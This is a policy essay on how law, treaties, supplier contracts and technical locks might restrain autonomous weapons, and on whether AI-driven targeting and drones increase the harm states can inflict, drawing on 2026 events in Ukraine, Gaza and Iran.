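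The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) mainly requires extra scrutiny of autonomous weapons. Most need approval from the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries before formal development, and again before troops receive them. The weapons must pass realistic tests against an enemy trying to defeat them. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for further instructions.

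Some weapons do not need the senior review. Supervised guns that protect ships and bases are exempt if they fire only at objects such as missiles. So are semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The second exemption is vague. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a hypothetical case in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether doing so would count as choosing its own targets.

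The directive also does not apply to non-weapon systems. CSIS argues that the update should treat the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. Otherwise the scrutiny would fall mainly on the drone, even if software elsewhere had selected the target.

The directive restricts the overnight software update that would let a supervised drone attack without supervision. An autonomous weapon made by modifying an existing one needs both rounds of approval, and field commanders may not make such a change on their own authority. But the officials who give approval all answer to the president, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need, which would easily include a losing war. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions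 of the defence act for fiscal 2026, so Congress is aware of the problem.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the 5 June order to update the directive, calls for rules that respect the chain of command and keep pace with AI. It also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but does not specify which existing safeguards, if any, are unnecessary.

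A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, questioning whether anyone had done enough analysis to rewrite the rules in 90 days (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker testing could lead to accidental attacks on American troops, allied forces or civilians. An enemy might even manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an attack, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June to six questions, including whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on their territory.

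These are mostly objections to an unsafe update. A safer directive would answer them but would still be easy to cancel. But Gallego's point about bases suggests a possible source of restraint, because an ally that can close its airspace has some power over how American forces behave and can use it without a vote in Congress.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026, and by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new text. It may have missed the deadline or finished an update without releasing it. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some legislators should find out before the public does. A foreign government would still have only the 2023 version to read, and no assurance that American forces would continue to follow it.

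The Pentagon is reorganising its forces around these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified command needs authority from Congress, but the memo says the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. The command will combine scattered drone programmes and build up large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons. It will create a senior headquarters with an interest in fielding drones quickly, though it will not necessarily remove operators.

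### An act of Congress

If the rules were in a statute, a president could not cancel them alone. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would write much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what it requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or stop it. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allowed manual control, and it would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

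A strict reading of the duty to allow supervision would rule out a drone that keeps attacking after it loses contact with its operator. The committee probably did not mean to go that far, since it largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for lethal autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Courts and officials could argue for years about whether supervising the launch counts as supervising the attack.

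The draft relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, which would have to confirm that weapons work against enemies who adapt. The administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A president who disliked the law could therefore weaken it without repeal by leaving the office too few people to do the tests.

The draft's clearest rule bans using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It is also one of the easiest to keep, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to software, even in an emergency. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. It is harder to decide how far AI should shape the information those humans see. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left that out.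 Under its draft, software could still recommend targets as long as a person ordered the launch.

The bill has moved slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212, eight days after the Senate voted 50 to 46 to bring its version to the floor, short of the 60 votes needed. In October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions on 8 December, but its announcement does not indicate whether the autonomy rules are still in the bill. The bill, which was not yet law, would give Donald Trump the defence spending he requested, apart from $350 billion in additional mandatory funds, according to Carter (2026)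 in *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*.

A statute can bind a president in wartime. During the Korean War, Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike that he thought would cut off supplies to the army. The Supreme Court ruled in June 1952 that he had no power to do so, and he gave the mills back. The steel companies could sue because they had lost control of their property. If the Pentagon broke a statute by changing a setting on a drone, no company would have that claim. The people most likely to suffer live abroad and would probably struggle to get an American court to hear them. Enforcement would depend largely on Congress, which would have to learn of the violation and be willing to cut off money during a war.

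Presidents can also claim that a statute does not fully bind them. When George W. Bush signed a law against cruel treatment of detainees in December 2005, he said he would interpret it consistently with his powers as commander in chief. A president at war could treat limits on drones the same way. A statute is most useful when a president wants to break the limits and Congress does not, but in an emergency Congress could agree to lift them. It took only three days to authorise force after the attacks of September 2001.

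### The landmine treaty

The 1997 Ottawa Convention is designed to bind its members in wartime. They promise "never under any circumstances" to use antipersonnel mines. A member can withdraw with six months' notice, but if it is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out, it stays bound until the conflict ends.

In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia, which has never joined. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. None of them was at war, so the wartime clause did not apply. The clause may have encouraged them to leave, because a state that waited for a Russian attack could not have lawfully left. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed.

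Ukraine joined the convention in 2006 and was still a member when Russia invaded in 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw in June 2025, but under the clause the withdrawal could not take effect while the war lasted. The following month, Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention. The United States had agreed to supply it with antipersonnel mines in November 2024, and Russia had been laying them throughout the war.

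The convention has no provision for suspension, and several other members objected. Ukraine's best legal argument was that Russia's invasion had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which it had joined. General treaty law allows that argument only if the change was unforeseen, among other conditions, and war is hard to call unforeseen when the treaty has a rule for members at war. Ukraine has a stronger moral case, since it was defending itself against an invader that had accepted no such limit. But the clause's drafters must have expected some members to be in that position.

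Ukraine turned back to mines despite the clause, but it had no lawful exit, so other members could continue to call its mine use a violation. Ukraine depended on those members for weapons and money, which gave it some reason to care. The departures of its neighbours are more damaging to the idea behind the clause, because five governments that thought a war might come left while they could.

If the talks in Geneva produce a protocol on autonomous weapons, it would presumably fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a similar clause but requires a year's notice instead of six months. States could make it harder to leave before a war by requiring longer notice. If the Ottawa Convention had required five years, the countries that gave notice in 2025 would have stayed bound until 2030. But longer notice would probably deter some states from joining, particularly those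 with dangerous neighbours.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to an army can make limits on its use a condition of sale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this, and the Pentagon's response showed how weak such limits are when the customer is a government.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, he formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its removal as soon as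 practical and within 180 days.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. He did not rule out autonomous weapons forever, so more reliable models might have changed that part of the company's limit.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. It objected to a company having a say in operational decisions. Both sides could therefore claim to oppose the same uses, at least for now. They disagreed about who should decide and whether the department could change its mind without asking the company.

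The courts have considered the separate question of whether the government could penalise Anthropic as it did. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under a 2018 procurement law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the department had ample support for treating the continued use of Claude in its systems as a national security risk.

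On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also said that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

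A complete victory could protect Anthropic from a blacklist, but it would not restore the limits on use, because the Pentagon could still buy from another company. A supplier's terms bind a government only while the government cannot easily do without that supplier. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within about a day of Anthropic's deadline. It said that its contract protected similar limits, but that the Pentagon could use its models for all lawful purposes.

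NSPM-11 goes further than any one contract. It requires national security agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time. A firm could perhaps still write a limit into a contract and sue over a breach, but it could no longer enforce the limit by switching off the product.

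The memorandum forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance and requires AI systems to follow the law. EPIC, a privacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to such protections. Neither requirement does much to limit autonomous weapons, since American law does not ban them and a promise to use AI lawfully leaves the Pentagon to decide whether to use them.

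The strongest objection to Anthropic's position is democratic. Voters elect a president and a Congress, not the managers of AI companies, to decide how their armed forces fight. Those managers' views may reflect their investors or their hopes of selling abroad, and a company might refuse for bad reasons. In 2022, Elon Musk declined Ukraine's request to extend his Starlink satellite internet to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet there. Some people thought he had prevented an escalation, and others thought he had protected an invader. Either way, a businessman made a military decision that Ukraine's elected government could not overrule.

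The reply is that a firm which refuses to sell does not set policy for anyone else. The government can find another supplier, build its own system or ask Congress to compel the sale. If it accepts a contract with limits, its own officials have agreed to them. Terms set openly before a war give the government time to make other plans, which it would not have if a firm cut off a service during an attack. The reply would be weaker if only one or two companies could make the best models and all of them refused, because their terms would then work much like a national policy.

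Even if the reply succeeds, it shows only that suppliers are entitled to impose limits, not that they are good at upholding them. A firm can drop its terms under commercial pressure, and it may be unable to see how soldiers use its product on a classified network. If Americans want a lasting rule against autonomous attack, an act of Congress would be more democratic than a supplier's terms and harder for a president to undo.

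### Locks on the weapon

A technical lock makes a forbidden use of a weapon impossible until somebody removes the lock. This avoids some of the problems of law, because no judge has to stop a drone that cannot fire without a command. But an army can usually replace the code or chip that enforces the lock, since it has the weapon, engineers who understand it and as much time as the war allows.

Armies already field weapons that stay under human control because their owners leave autonomy switched off. According to Just Security, Anduril's Altius drones can find and track targets and coordinate as a group without a pilot. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. If so, human control depends on the design of the controls and the procedures for using them, and the owner could change either.

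Nuclear weapons provide a better model. From 1959 to 1963, Britain operated American Thor missiles that neither country could fire alone, because a British officer and an American officer each had to turn a key. In 1962, the United States also began to fit coded locks, called permissive action links, to the nuclear weapons it kept with its allies in Europe, so that an ally that seized a bomb would not have the code. These locks worked partly because the allies could not readily make a replacement warhead, whereas a replacement flight computer for a drone is much easier to get.

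A lock on autonomous attack could use the same idea with more keyholders. Each drone would accept only software that carried a valid digital signature, and no single body would hold the whole signing key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret like this in 1979. To require any two shares, take a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number. If the secret is 7, the line might be

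y = 7 + 3x

and three holders could receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 7. One holder alone learns nothing, because lines with every possible starting point pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, and a curve in place of the line can require three or more shares. Newer methods let the holders sign software jointly without ever assembling the key, so nobody can keep a copy and use it again.

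Choosing how many shares to require is harder than the mathematics, because the number has to balance the risk of misuse against the risk that some holders are dead or out of reach. If any three of five holders can approve a change, the army can lose two and still act, but if all five have to agree, a missile strike that killed one holder could block software changes across the whole fleet. Ordinary repairs would also need signatures unless the software that controls firing were separate from the rest.

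The holders must also have different interests. A defence ministry, a parliamentary committee and a national court might disagree in peacetime but all approve the same request within an hour of an invasion. A foreign holder would be more independent, but few governments would let another state veto their defence, and the foreign state might use its share to extract concessions. A supplier could hold a share, although NSPM-11 would seem to forbid this in the United States if the firm's refusal could block a change the Pentagon wanted. The memorandum does not expressly rule out a share for Congress or an ally.

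Finally, replacing the lock has to take longer than opening it. If the army could fit new flight computers in a week, the keyholders' veto would last only a week. A lock could last longer if the weapon depended on a part that only an outside supplier made, and if tampering with the lock also disabled the weapon. No army is known to have put such a lock on its drones.

Ukraine's experience with American missiles shows how an outside veto can work in wartime, even without codes. Until November 2024, Washington did not allow Ukraine to fire American long-range ATACMS missiles into Russia. Ukraine largely had to accept this restriction because it could not replace the missiles and needed more American weapons. Meanwhile, it built its own long-range drones and used them to hit targets deep inside Russia.

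## Does automation increase the harm a state can inflict?

Ukraine could strike Russia without American missiles because long-range drones had become cheap enough to build in large numbers. Whether such weapons increase the total harm a state can do depends on what "scale" means. The word can refer to four things:

- **Deaths per attack.** One atomic bomb killed at least 70,000 people in Hiroshima, while a small attack drone usually kills one or two.
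- **Attacks per day.** An air force might hit 20 targets a day or 1,000.
- **Duration.** A campaign lasts only until the attacker runs out of weapons, money, people or things worth hitting.
- **Number of actors.** A method of killing that only a few rich states can afford is less dangerous than one open to any government or militia.

Automation can increase the number of attacks a state can make while reducing the harm each one does. An army that replaces 500-pound bombs with drones that each carry a grenade will probably kill fewer people per attack, but it can afford far more attacks.

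### Russell's scalability argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known case that autonomous weapons will allow killing on a new scale. He presented it in one of the BBC's Reith Lectures in December 2021, which Scott, in *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, summarises and criticises. The argument has three premises:

1. Large-scale killing has needed people roughly in proportion to its size. Ten times as many rifles need about ten times as many soldiers to fire them.
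2. An autonomous weapon needs nobody to aim it or fly it.
3. Such weapons can be small and cheap. Russell suggested that a shipping container could hold a million lethal drones.

Russell concludes that a few people could do what used to take an army. His argument is not a pacifist one, and in evidence to a UK parliamentary committee he said that his objection was not about the morality of defence research in general.

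The second premise is true, but aiming and flying are a small part of the work. The US Air Force deployed 54,955 people for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, according to its *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). About 7,000 were aircrew, while nearly 22,000 worked in logistics and maintenance. If software had replaced all the aircrew, about 87% of the force would have remained.

Russell could reply that a disposable drone needs no mechanics, runway or tanker aircraft. That is a good reply for short-range drones, which a soldier can launch from a field. It is weaker for weapons that must cross a sea or get past air defences, because those tend to be bigger, more expensive and harder to launch in large numbers.

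### A bottleneck example

An army can attack only if it has found a target, someone has approved the attack and a weapon is available. As a first approximation:

attacks per day = the smallest of (targets found, approvals given, munitions available)

Suppose that each day an army finds 50 targets, has enough officers to approve 400 attacks, and receives 300 munitions. The number of targets limits it to 50 attacks a day. The table shows what happens as the army automates.

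| Change | Targets found | Approvals | Munitions | Attacks per day | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 400 | 300 | 50 | Targets |
| Software finds more targets | 1,000 | 400 | 300 | 300 | Munitions |
| Cheap drones increase munitions | 1,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 400 | Approvals |
| Drones attack without approval | 1,000 | Not needed | 5,000 | 1,000 | Targets |

The software finds 20 times as many targets, but attacks rise only sixfold. Adding drones then multiplies the munitions by nearly 17 and raises attacks by only a third. Better software would not increase attacks at this point, because the officers are already approving as many as they can.

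In the first two rows, a promise of human approval does not reduce the number of attacks the army can carry out. It limits attacks only when targets and munitions are both plentiful, and dropping it then would raise the number from 400 to 1,000. A government could therefore make the promise sincerely, keep it for years without effort and still be under strong pressure to break it later.

### Drones in Ukraine

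Drones cause most of the deaths at the front in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, says they account for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) puts Russian casualties from drones at 302,000 for the year to late October, or about 1,000 a day.

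ArmyInform is a Ukrainian military news agency, and Ukraine has reason to report high numbers. The Unmanned Systems Forces, Ukraine's specialist drone branch, keep a narrower count that includes only losses verified in the military's Delta software (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine’s drone pilots hit 76.5% more Russian infantry than two months ago*). They counted 2,699 Russian infantry killed or wounded in the first five days of October, or about 540 a day.

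These numbers show what cheap munitions can do, but they are weak evidence for Russell's second premise. A pilot usually steers each attack drone by watching its camera feed, so flying ten times as many at once takes about ten times as many pilots. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said each drone had its own operator.

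Supply has grown very quickly. By October 2026, Ukraine's defence procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and ordered 5.5 times as many, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. (The headline overstates the rise: 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270%, and the ministry was counting deliveries, not production.)

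AI helps drones mainly in the last stretch of a flight, when jamming is heaviest. The operator still picks every target, but software steers the drone into it even if the radio link fails. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. A brigade that used to need eight or nine drones to destroy a vehicle might then need one or two. The software has the same effect as a larger stock of drones and saves pilots' time.

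Drones have also helped both sides to keep fighting. Fratsyvir (2026), in *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, reports Zelensky's account of captured Russian plans for 2027. Ukraine relies partly on foreign money, including €1.2 billion that the European Union paid out on 7 October for drones and missiles. With drones, a country short of soldiers can hold a front for longer, provided its factories keep producing and its lenders keep lending.

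### Attack rates in Gaza and Iran

Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) compares how many targets the American and Israeli armed forces said they had hit in recent wars. Airwars is a British group that monitors civilian harm. The table uses Airwars' figures, except for the 38-day American total in Iran, from The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, and the 2003 total, from the Air Force.

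| Campaign | Period | Declared total | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, from 2014 | First six months | Just over 3,000 targets | About 17 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | 52 days | Over 1,000 targets | About 20 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 12 days | 900 targets | 75 |
| Israel in Gaza, 2023 | First 23 days | 11,000 targets | 478 |
| Israel in Lebanon, September 2024 | First day | 1,600 targets | 1,600 |
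| United States in Iran, 2026 | First 4 days | Over 2,000 targets | Over 500 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | First 38 days | Over 13,000 targets | About 340 |
| US-led coalition in Iraq, 2003 | 30 days | 19,898 aim points | About 660 |

The campaigns since 2023 look much faster than the ones against Islamic State and in Yemen. But the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 14 years before the Pentagon founded Project Maven, appears to have been about as fast as the American campaign in Iran. The figure for 2003 counts aim points, the spots where bombs should land, and one target can contain several. Israel's final figures for the 2026 war, which The Jerusalem Post published, list about 4,000 targets with 6,700 components. If American targets had the same ratio, the United States hit about 570 components a day in Iran, slightly fewer than the daily number of aim points in 2003.

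That conversion is rough because sources don't define a target consistently. Airwars estimated that Israel hit about 2,000 targets in its first four days of bombing Iran. Ynet's *Why Israel is now striking more targets in Iran than US* cites an Israeli research institute's count of about 600 Israeli strikes in five days. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports an official total of over 15,000 American and Israeli targets by day 14 and attributes more than half of them to Israel. That Israeli share is nearly twice what Israel later claimed for the whole 38 days.

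CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the 1,000 targets that the United States hit on the first day as ten times what was possible before Maven, the targeting software. This is hard to reconcile with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 21 March that year, coalition aircraft flew nearly 1,000 strike sorties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003), and one aircraft can hit several targets in a sortie. The 1991 war against Iraq averaged a similar 930 air-to-ground sorties a day, or about 40,000 in 43 days, according to LegiStorm's *Operation Desert Storm Air War* (1996), a summary of a government audit.

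But the forces in those wars were much larger. The coalition deployed 466,985 people in 2003, and nearly four-fifths of the aim points it struck were in support of troops or in zones where aircrews searched for Iraqi forces. The 2026 campaign reached a similar rate without a ground invasion, which is some evidence that fewer people can now direct the same amount of bombing.

### What AI contributed

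The Pentagon has not published how many of the targets in Iran came from AI, but the timing of the attacks gives some clues. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that builds Maven, declined to comment on the system's performance in Iran.

On the first day, American forces worked from a target list that US Central Command had kept for years, so the record start did not depend on software finding 1,000 new targets overnight. The pace then fell, probably because commanders were saving missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It rose again between days 7 and 10, once Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to fly in close and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. CSIS attributes the later pace of 300 to 500 targets a day to the need to repair aircraft, rest crews and develop new targets, which takes time even with Maven.

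In July, during a further two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, recommended stopping because his forces had hit most of the targets on their list. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026) adds that a shortage of interceptors and talks led by Oman also influenced President Trump's decision to pause. But by early December, American aircraft were bombing Iran's coast almost every other day, according to *US Has Bombed Iran’s Coast Almost Every Other Day* (DeCamp, 2026). Later totals are unknown because the Pentagon has stopped disclosing most of its strikes, according to *Pentagon Has Not Disclosed Most US Strikes on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026).

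There is better evidence that AI saves staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that in exercises, soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the team that handled urgent targets in Iraq in 2003, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Tech Brew has since applied the figure of 20 to Iran, although it comes from exercises against practice targets.

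The comparison probably exaggerates the saving. According to the Air Force's record, the whole air operations centre had a staff of 1,966 in March 2003. They planned more than 41,000 sorties in a month, including tanker and transport flights, and only 842 missions went after leaders, suspected weapons sites and other urgent or moving targets. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, makes a more modest claim. According to Hvylya, citing *The Economist*, he says Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people.

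In Gaza, AI seems to have eased the main limit on Israeli bombing, which was the supply of targets. Before October 2023, the Israeli air force would run out of militarily valuable targets if it hit 100 to 200 a day, according to reporting by the magazine +972 that Airwars cites. A former Israeli chief of staff said one AI system could produce about 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously.

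Israel also loosened its rules. A *New York Times* investigation in December 2024 found that an order on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. In earlier wars with Hamas, officers had often approved strikes only if they expected no civilian deaths, and the limit had rarely reached ten. The software and the order reinforced each other, because the software produced long lists of junior fighters and their addresses, and the order allowed the air force to bomb their homes. But the order would have raised deaths per attack even if analysts had found every target by hand. Israel was also bombing a neighbouring territory that had no air defences, with American bombs that arrived throughout the war.

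Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) quotes an official who says that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Attack rates have not risen fiftyfold. This is consistent with the bottleneck example, in which speeding up one step helps only until another step becomes the slowest.

More attacks do not necessarily win wars. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking ships and American bases. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". If leaders respond to disappointment by ordering more strikes, faster targeting could prolong a war as easily as shorten it.

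### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst of unconventional weapons, thinks some drone swarms belong in the same category as chemical weapons. He defines a drone swarm as several drones that work together towards shared objectives, so a thousand drones flown by pilots who never coordinate would not count. His claim covers only armed, fully autonomous swarms, in which the drones move and choose targets by themselves.

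Kallenborn, in *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, gives two reasons to class drone swarms as weapons of mass destruction. A swarm can exceed any threshold for mass casualties, because its owner can always add more drones. It also cannot reliably tell civilians from soldiers, because machine judgment is limited and many drones reacting to one another add complexity. He compares the potential harm to that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and perhaps small nuclear weapons. Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *Drone Swarms as Weapons of Mass Destruction*, has since examined the question under the law of armed conflict.

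The threshold argument would also make rifles and ordinary incendiary bombs weapons of mass destruction, though few people would call them that. Enough of either can exceed any threshold, as the American raid on Tokyo in March 1945 showed for incendiary bombs. A swarm might be different because one decision could launch all of it. Whether it then counts as one weapon or 10,000 small ones is a matter of definition.

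It is unclear from official definitions whether a drone swarm could be a weapon of mass destruction. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined the term to cover atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapon with comparable destructive effects. A large enough swarm might meet that definition, but no state has shown that it has one. The definition in American criminal law is broader and includes ordinary bombs, so prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction made from a pressure cooker.

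Russell also calls autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction, partly because he worries that an attacker could use them selectively, killing everyone of a certain age or ethnic group and leaving the buildings standing. Kallenborn worries that the weapons will not be selective enough, so better recognition software would weaken his case but strengthen Russell's.

Critics dispute the comparison with weapons of mass destruction. Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist, accepts that there could be a case for banning small autonomous weapons that target people, but he doubts that they are on a par with weapons of mass destruction or landmines, according to the University of Surrey's *Reith lectures miss the point in debate about AI in the military*. Others dislike the label "weapons of mass destruction" because it groups very different dangers together. Before the Iraq War, critics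 say, it made chemical and biological weapons sound as dangerous as nuclear ones. Kallenborn (*In Defense of 'WMD'*, 2020) acknowledges the problem but thinks the term still affects how governments treat a weapon.

Kallenborn concedes that swarms are unlikely to do as much harm as most major nuclear weapons. The National Interest's *The U.S. Army's New Weapon of Mass Destruction* reports that he considers them less suitable than nuclear weapons for deterring an attack, because armies can defend against them. In *Swarming Drones*, he adds that they are vulnerable to measures that disrupt their information and that they need a strong industrial base. This limits how many actors could use a large swarm, although a militia might manage a small one.

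### Would greater precision spare civilians?

Precision has reduced the harm from bombing before. British crews in 1941 could rarely hit anything smaller than a city, but a modern air force can hit one building. The human rights group HRANA counted more than 1,100 civilians killed across Iran in the first days of the 2026 war, a terrible number but a small fraction of the deaths in the one-night firebombing of Tokyo in 1945. A drone that finds a single soldier in a trench could be even more selective. The World Economic Forum's *What if* (2015) describes many supporters' hope that autonomous weapons will eventually be selective enough to save more civilians than human soldiers would.

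Russell replies that this assumes the number of attacks will stay the same. Suppose that 10% of attacks hit civilians by mistake. An army making 50 attacks a day makes five mistakes. If software halves the error rate but allows 400 attacks a day, the army makes 20 mistakes. The error rate would have to fall to 1.25% to keep mistakes at five.

Supporters can answer that the total number of mistakes matters more than the daily number. If an enemy has 5,000 targets and the army will hit them all, halving the error rate halves the mistakes, however fast the strikes come. A quicker campaign might also end the war sooner. So the disagreement is partly about whether the list of targets is fixed. In Iran, Cooper was running short of targets in July and advised a halt. In Gaza, the software kept adding targets, which removed a reason to stop.

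The data do not show a clear gain from precision. Dividing Airwars' counts of civilian deaths by the number of declared targets gives about one death for every four targets in Yemen in 2025, every four or five in Iran in June 2025, and every six on the first day in Lebanon. In Gaza's first month, the ratio was roughly one for every two or three. These comparisons are crude because the death counts are minimums and the targets differ. Still, the war in Gaza, which has the best-known AI targeting systems, has the highest ratio of deaths to targets. Looser rules and a dense population are both plausible reasons.

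*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that Maven's image recognition reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where the United States introduced it in December 2017. Harm went up, but President Trump had loosened the rules for strikes there earlier that year, and which strikes used the software remains secret. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. American helicopters attacked it, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show who was inside.

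Precision also cannot correct a mistaken belief about a target. On the first day of the 2026 war, a strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, according to O'Connor. The building had once belonged to a military complex. Officials quoted in the press blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its findings. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up the error if it copies existing practice. He also said armed forces could ask for software that helps prevent civilian harm, but rarely do.

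### Defences, nuclear weapons and machetes

Defences are improving too. Ukraine shot down a record 24,000 small Russian drones in August 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine downed a record 24,000 Russian copter drones in August*). Against larger drones, it uses interceptors that can cost under $2,000, while the Russian Geran attack drone is generally estimated to cost tens of thousands of dollars. At those prices, the defender can afford to miss several times. Some Gulf states reported stopping 80–90% of incoming drones and missiles during the first weeks of the war with Iran.

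A high interception rate can collapse when the interceptors run out. Suppose a city has 500 interceptors, each with a 90% chance of stopping a drone. If 500 drones attack, about 50 get through. If 2,000 attack, the interceptors stop 450 and the other 1,550 get through. If each drone that gets through does the same damage, an attack four times as large does 31 times as much damage. Attackers also adapt. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia added jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptors. Many of the people most at risk, such as villagers in a civil war, have no air defences.

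Nuclear weapons are a more basic problem for Russell's first premise. The aircraft that bombed Hiroshima had a crew of 12, so by 1945 the number of people an attack could kill no longer depended on the number of attackers. A nuclear-armed submarine with about 150 sailors could kill millions. Drones do not increase the maximum harm that the nine nuclear-armed states could inflict.

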